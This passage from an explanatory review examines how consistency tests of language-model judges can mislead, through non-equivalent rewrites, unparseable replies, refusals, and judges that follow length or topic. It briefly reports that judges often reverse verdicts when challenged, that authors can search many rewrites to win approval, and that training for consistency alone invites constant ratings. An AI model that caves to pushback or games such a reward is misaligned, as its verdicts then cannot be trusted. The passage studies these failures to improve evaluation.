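The first two studies are the most similar, since both measure how many verdicts change beyond those that change on a rerun. Their baselines differ because Weng and colleagues reran only the original. This matters little for Claude Haiku 4.5, which appears in both studies and rarely changes its verdict on a rerun. It lost 4.4 points of agreement when Bellibatlu and colleagues reworded the factuality instructions, and its excess flip rate was 3.6% when Weng and colleagues reworded the safety policy. These figures are reasonably comparable, though the items and rewrites were different. For a noisier judge such as DeepSeek-V3.2,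 the difference in baselines could change the result. The coherence figure of 0.181 isn't comparable with any result for a two-way verdict.

The net change in accuracy gives only a minimum for the share of verdicts that changed, because changes in opposite directions cancel. When Moon and colleagues renamed variables, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy on incorrect Python programs fell by 11.7 points, so at least 11.7% of its verdicts on those programs changed. Even this minimum exceeds the average loss for factuality in *JudgeSense*.

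The other three figures are useful mainly within their own studies. The peer-review scores use different scales, and the accuracies from the *Judge Reliability Harness* are meaningful only when compared with the accuracy on exact duplicates. The number of faults in *SANE* depends on how many tests the agent writes.

None of these studies tests rewrites of the instruction, the policy and the item with the same judges on the same task. The large effects of comments in code may therefore reflect older judges or unusually misleading edits. They don't establish that judges are generally more sensitive to changes in the item than in the instruction.

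## What can a high or a low consistency score not show?

A changed verdict shows a fault in the judge only if the original and mutated inputs should receive the same verdict. If they shouldn't, or if the tester's software misreads the replies, a good judge gets a low score. A judge can also get a high score while ignoring what it is supposed to assess.

### How testers check equivalence

For code, the usual check is to run both versions on the same tests. A difference in the results proves that the versions are not equivalent, but matching results may only mean that the tests missed a difference. Shu and colleagues define an equivalent mutant as one that behaves like the original on every possible test, and no general procedure can decide whether two programs are equivalent in this sense. Suppose an edit changes only what a program does with an empty list, and none of the tests includes one.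 The edited program passes every test, so if a judge notices the fault and rejects the program, the tester records an inconsistency even though the judge is right.

Software can help recognise equivalent code, but it also makes mistakes. Shu and colleagues compared detection methods on about 4,400 pairs of Java and C programs. Language models they had trained for the task did best, and models they only prompted did worse. A tester who asks a chatbot whether two programs are equivalent is therefore using one of the weaker methods.

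Edits that preserve behaviour by design, such as renaming a variable everywhere it appears, are safer. Even then, equal behaviour justifies expecting equal scores only if the judge is assessing behaviour. If it is rating readability, replacing `total_sum` with a random string should lower the score.

A policy has no output to compare, so people have to read the original and the rewrite to check that they are equivalent. In the study by Weng and colleagues, three annotators accepted 97% of the supposedly equivalent rewrites at first reading, and the rest were rewritten until all three accepted them. This check is strict, but all three annotators can miss the same difference. In the study's example of a synonym rewrite, "private information" becomes "confidential data" and "authorization" becomes "consent". An employer might authorise the release of a personnel file without the employee's consent,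 so a judge could reasonably reach different verdicts under the two clauses.

Annotators are also expensive, and Weng and colleagues' software can run without them. In that case, it checks only that a rewrite is about as long as the original, differs from it and contains the words for the verdicts, so a rewrite that changed "must" to "need not" would pass.

Oesterheld had models reword critiques of arguments, mostly with small changes, and approved 398 of the results by hand. A careful reader can catch shifts in meaning that a length check would miss, but one reader's approvals don't show how often a second reader would object. This matters for critiques because changing one word, such as "refutes" to "weakens" in "this refutes the argument", can make the claim very different.

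In the current version of *JudgeSense*, a program applies fixed rules to check that both instructions in a pair call for the same set of answers, that neither reverses the meaning of an answer, that each names the quality being judged, and that the two are not almost identical. These rules catch mechanical faults, but they can't establish that a competent reader would take "which response is better" and "pick the stronger response" as the same question. No person or model rated the forty pairs for this release, so Bellibatlu and colleagues present the equivalence of the paired instructions as an assumption and print all the instructions for readers to inspect.

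### The withdrawn first version of JudgeSense

Bellibatlu and colleagues have good reason to check for reversed answers. For the first version of *JudgeSense*, they asked GPT-4o-mini whether the two instructions in each of 500 pairs asked a judge to do the same thing, and it accepted 494 pairs. Four of the five instructions for judging factual accuracy used YES for an accurate response, but the fifth asked whether the response contained errors, so YES meant the opposite. A judge that understood both questions had to change its answer, and the score counted that change as an inconsistency. About 50 pairs included the reversed instruction, so GPT-4o-mini must have accepted most of them.

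Eight of the nine judges had almost the same flip rate on this task, about 37%. When Bellibatlu and colleagues translated the reversed answers back, the agreement of all eight rose from 0.63 to 1.00. They have since withdrawn these figures, but they still conclude from the pattern that when very different judges have the same flip rate, the cause is probably in the test.

They first defended the reversed instruction as a realistic example of how researchers reword questions. They now regard handling a reversed question as a separate skill, and point out that removing such pairs can only raise measured consistency because these pairs are among the hardest. Both views are reasonable. A tester whose colleagues use both kinds of question can keep these pairs if the software converts the answers to the same form before comparing them.

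The first version also showed each pair of candidates in only one order. All nine judges chose A every time when comparing the relevance of passages, and eight did so when comparing the quality of responses, which gave them a perfect consistency score of 1.00. The judges may have favoured the first option, or the better candidate may have come first in much of the source data. Bellibatlu and colleagues could not distinguish between these explanations. The current version presents each pair in both orders, and a typical judge now chooses A about half the time.

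### Unreadable replies and refusals

Software has to turn each reply into a verdict, but some replies aren't in the requested format. When asked for a coherence rating from 1 to 5, one judge in the first version of *JudgeSense* often wrote phrases such as "somewhat coherent" instead of a number.

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that rigid scoring has exaggerated how sensitive language models are to wording. They tested seven models on six sets of questions, each with twelve wordings of the prompt. Common scoring methods either look for an exact answer in the model's text or compare the probabilities that the model assigns to the answer options. With probability scoring, Gemma-2's accuracy on the ARC-Challenge questions ranged from 0.25 to 0.90 across the wordings, with a standard deviation of 0.28. When a second language model compared Gemma-2's replies with the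 correct answers, the standard deviation was only 0.005. On mathematics problems, where the scoring software already recognised equivalent expressions, the software and the second model gave similarly stable results.

This is good evidence that scoring caused most of the swings in accuracy. It doesn't show that wording had little effect on individual answers, because changes in individual answers can cancel out in the average. Hua and colleagues also had people mark a sample of replies. For 27% of the questions, at least one of the twelve wordings changed whether the reply was correct, and this rose to 48% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions.

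The objection is weaker against the current *JudgeSense*. Its judges reply with a single label from a short list, which leaves little for the software to interpret. The same software also parses the repeated runs, so parsing errors unrelated to wording also raise the baseline. But the objection still applies if one wording produces more unreadable replies than the other.

When Claude Sonnet compared the relevance of medical passages, 32.7% of its replies were unreadable for one set of wordings and 12.2% for the other. Bellibatlu and colleagues count an unreadable reply as a disagreement, so much of the judge's measured loss of 0.158 came from the format of its replies. They don't treat this result as evidence about wording.

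Sonnet also refused 249 of the 1,000 calls on this task. Counting these refusals as unreadable replies would put its rate of format errors at 41.7%, but the true rate is 22.4% of the calls it tried to answer. Refusals are also hard to score. Counting each one as a disagreement treats the judge as if it had given two conflicting verdicts, while treating refusal as an extra label would give a perfect score to a judge that refuses everything.

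Bellibatlu and colleagues leave refusals out of the score and separately report how often only one of the two wordings led to a refusal. This is clearer, but the score covers only the items the judge agreed to assess, and the wording may have influenced which items those were. Sonnet's agreement across wordings could be anywhere from 0.486 to 0.746, depending on what the missing verdicts would have been.

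Unreadable replies also explain why the excess flip rate of Gemini 3 Flash in the study by Weng and colleagues could be anywhere from 7.6% to 26.6%. Of its 735 replies under equivalent policies, 153 were unreadable. The researchers asked for a fixed format in the prompt but did not use the providers' settings for enforcing one, because Gemini returned ordinary prose even with its setting on. A working way to enforce the format may lead to far fewer unreadable replies, so the higher figure applies to this judge in this set-up.

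### High scores from judges that ignore the content

A judge that gives every item the same verdict is perfectly consistent and can even appear fairly accurate. On the coherence task in *JudgeSense*, a judge that rated every summary 4 would match the human rating 34.8% of the time, compared with 45.2% for the best of the 25 real judges.

Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore checked how widely each judge spread its verdicts. No judge gave nearly all its verdicts the same label, and on coherence every judge used at least four of the five ratings. This rules out judges that always give the same verdict, but not judges that follow an irrelevant feature such as length. In the human data behind the preference task, people chose the longer response in about 70% of usable comparisons. A judge that always picked the longer response would vary its verdicts, never change them when the instruction was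 reworded, and still be right about 70% of the time. The researchers removed this shortcut by including equal numbers of pairs in which the longer and the shorter response won. They advise benchmark publishers to report what rules like this one would score.

A more direct check is a label-changing control, an edit that changes the correct verdict. In the worked example, the judge approved program A in all ten runs before the renaming and all ten after it. Both a careful judge and one that approves everything would give these results. To tell them apart, the tester can plant a fault in program A, perhaps by changing `<` to `<=` in a loop so that it runs once too often, and run the judge ten more times. The careful judge should approve the faulty program in almost none of these runs, while the other would still approve it in all ten.

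Weng and colleagues' switch from a strict to a lenient policy served the same purpose and showed that their judges were not ignoring the policy. But a judge can pass a control without judging well. For example, a judge that rejects everything will pass a control that checks whether it rejects programs with planted faults.

Delcourt, Ben Chaaben and colleagues (2026) measured both sides of this problem in *Breaking Models to Test the Judge*. Their judges compare a written description of a software system with a class diagram, which shows the system's main concepts, their properties and the relations between them. The judge lists every apparent fault in the diagram. The researchers made 547 faulty versions of 50 diagrams, each with one planted fault, such as a deleted concept or one added from an unrelated field. They tested three models as judges, each with two prompts.

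Overall, the judges detected 82.4% of the planted faults. They found 97.8% of the unrelated properties the researchers had added, but only 62.3% of the property deletions. Annotators also checked all 428 complaints the judges made about ten diagrams with no planted faults.

| Model | Planted faults detected | Complaints that were valid |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.3-codex | 87.1% | 63.7% |
| gpt-5-mini | 86.6% | 35.5% |
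| gemma4:e4b | 73.4% | 31.6% |

The first two models did equally well at detecting faults, but nearly two-thirds of gpt-5-mini's complaints were false alarms, compared with just over a third of gpt-5.3-codex's.

A long list of complaints can also raise the detection rate by luck. The software counts a fault as detected if any complaint is similar enough to a description of the fault, so every extra complaint is another chance of a match. A tester could estimate the number of lucky matches by comparing the same description with the judge's complaints about the unedited diagram, which doesn't contain the fault.

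Delcourt and colleagues suggest using planted faults as a cheap way to compare judges before paying for expert review. Across their six combinations of model and prompt, the detection rate and the share of valid complaints had a correlation of 0.624, which is not statistically significant with only six data points (p is about 0.19). The validity figures are also uncertain because the annotators at first agreed on only 65% of the complaints.

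Edits meant to change the correct label need checking, just as edits meant to preserve it do. The researchers inspected 79 difficult cases and found that in 10 of them the planted fault hardly made the diagram worse. A judge that didn't mention such a fault may have been right to leave it out.

### Rewrites that nobody tried

A consistency score covers only the kinds of rewrite that were tested. *JudgeSense* uses a fixed set of five instructions for each task, not a random sample of all the ways to ask the question, and Bellibatlu and colleagues limit their conclusions to these wordings.

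A different kind of edit can reverse the judges' ranking. When Weng and colleagues added irrelevant notes to a policy, such as a version number and a review date, GPT-5.4-mini changed 10.5% of its verdicts and Gemini 3 Flash changed 2.5%. Under equivalent rewording, Gemini had the highest excess flip rate of the four smaller judges and GPT-5.4-mini had the lowest. Random variation would explain part of the 10.5%, since GPT-5.4-mini's rerun disagreement was 6.8%. But it would produce flips in both directions, and the flips after such notes went mostly from "safe" to "unsafe".

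Most published scores describe average stability, which is how often a verdict stays the same under a typical rewrite. A judge meets the stricter standard of worst-case stability only if no acceptable rewrite changes its verdict. This standard matters when a writer benefits from the verdict and can try many versions of the text.

If 1% of harmless rewrites turn a rejection into an approval, a tester who tries one rewrite of each rejected program will find a flip rate of about 1% and may call the judge stable. But an author who tries 100 different rewrites of one program has a 63% chance of finding at least one that gets approved.

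One counterexample disproves worst-case stability, but no number of successful tests can establish it. If none of 100 randomly chosen rewrites changes a verdict, the true share of rewrites that would change one could still be about 3%, at 95% confidence. This limit applies only to rewrites produced in the same way. For example, a test that only renames variables would not have revealed how strongly the comment "correct code" influenced the judges in the study by Moon and colleagues.

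These tests also start a new call for each version, so the judge never sees its earlier verdict or an objection to it. *Jagged Judges* (2026) reports that judges often reverse their verdicts when challenged. *Stability vs. Manipulability* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) reports the same even for judges that were very stable when asked again in neutral terms. Whether a judge keeps its verdict when someone argues against it therefore needs a separate test.

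### Does consistency indicate competence?

If two versions of an input call for the same verdict and the judge gives different ones, at least one of its verdicts is wrong. A flip rate of 30% therefore means that at least 15% of the judge's verdicts are wrong. A flip rate of zero doesn't show that the judge is accurate, because it could be wrong every time.

Oesterheld wants to know whether consistency is still a useful sign of competence in subjects without an answer key, such as philosophy. For example, researchers disagree about whether insects are conscious, so they can't easily reward a model for the right answer. But they can agree that the model should give the same answer to two wordings of the question. Models can write the rewordings and compare the answers automatically, which would make consistency easy to use as a training signal.

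He tested the idea on LMCA, a dataset created at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The research group Epoch AI describes it as 560 texts that each defend a position in a field such as philosophy or decision theory, with 1,461 arguments against them. Experts rated the quality of each argument. The dataset's creators estimate that even an ideal judge's ratings would correlate at only about 0.85 with the experts' ratings, because experts disagree with each other.

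Oesterheld measured how often each judge ranked arguments differently from the experts, weighting some mistakes more than others. He then measured each judge's inconsistency on the 398 rewrites using the squared gap, adjusted for range compression, with 20 to 40 runs per version. If consistent judges are more competent, inconsistency and ranking error should rise together.

| What varied between judges | Correlation | p-value | Rank correlation |
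|---|---|---|---|
| The model (32 models), without one outlier | 0.38 | 0.030 | 0.36 |
| The model, with the outlier | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Prompt and temperature (116 settings of GPT-5 Nano) | 0.24 | 0.0095 | 0.28 |
| Prompt and temperature (105 settings of Claude Haiku 3) | 0.03 | 0.78 | 0.13 |

The outlier is a Qwen model that was about ten times as inconsistent as the next-worst model. Including it halves the ordinary correlation but hardly affects the rank correlation, so the link across models doesn't depend on leaving it out. The link is loose, however, as GPT-4.1 Nano, a small model, was among the most consistent.

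Even if more consistent models tend to be better judges, training a particular model to be more consistent may not improve its judgement, because general capability could explain both. A commenter on Oesterheld's post, who had studied similar questions, reported that consistency clearly rises with general capability.

Comparing prompts for a single model addresses the question more directly. Oesterheld combined expert-written instructions and rated examples at random, and also varied the temperature, which had no significant relation to inconsistency or ranking error. For GPT-5 Nano, the correlation between inconsistency and ranking error was 0.24. This is unlikely to be due to chance, but it means that inconsistency accounts for only about 6% of the variation in ranking error. If both measures followed a bell curve, picking the most consistent of the 116 settings would yield a judge with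 a ranking error about 0.6 standard deviations lower than average, compared with about 2.5 for picking the setting with the lowest measured error.

The true link may be stronger than the measured one, since random error in both measurements weakens a correlation and the error margins of the 116 settings nearly all overlap. But Claude Haiku 3 showed almost no link, and Oesterheld could not collect more data because Anthropic had retired the model.

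*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes an experiment that shows how much a judge's consistency and competence can differ. The experiment used a newer judge, Qwen 3.6-27B trained on expert ratings from the same dataset. The judge rates each argument with a single digit, and its score is the average of the ten possible digits, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each. This removes the randomness of sampling.

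A consistency score could hardly have shown that training improved the judge, because rewording an argument hardly changed the judge's rating even before training. Yet in one test set, the untrained judge gave at least 0.9 out of 1 to 29% of the model-written arguments that experts had rated 0.1 or lower. After training, it rated none of them that high. On one of the five divisions of the data, its ranking error fell from 0.111 to 0.076, and to 0.053 with longer training.

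The untrained judge's mistakes may slightly overstate the problem, because the dataset's creators used other judges to select the model-written arguments, and this favoured arguments that judges overrate. The trained judge kept its advantage on reworded arguments, so it had not just memorised the wording of its training examples. The researchers acknowledge that it may still rely on superficial cues that remain after rewording.

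Training a judge for consistency alone would be risky because the easiest way to become consistent is to give every item the same rating. Adding other logical rules doesn't necessarily prevent this. Oesterheld mentions the rule that a statement A must be at least as probable as "A and B", but a model that answers 50% to everything obeys that rule too.

Dividing by the variance of the ratings, as Oesterheld does, removes the reward for giving every argument the same rating. But a judge could still score well by rating arguments by their topic, giving high marks to everything about decision theory and low marks to everything about ethics. Its ratings would vary between arguments and stay the same under any rewording, but they would not measure the quality of the arguments.

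Oesterheld's results don't show how likely this is, because nobody had optimised his 116 settings for consistency. Training would select for consistency much more strongly, and a weak correlation among randomly chosen prompts could then disappear. Consistency seems more promising as an addition to training on expert ratings and label-changing edits, since judges that give constant ratings or rate by topic would do badly on those. To test whether it helps, researchers could train two copies of a judge on the same expert ratings, also reward only one for consistency, and compare how well they rate new arguments.
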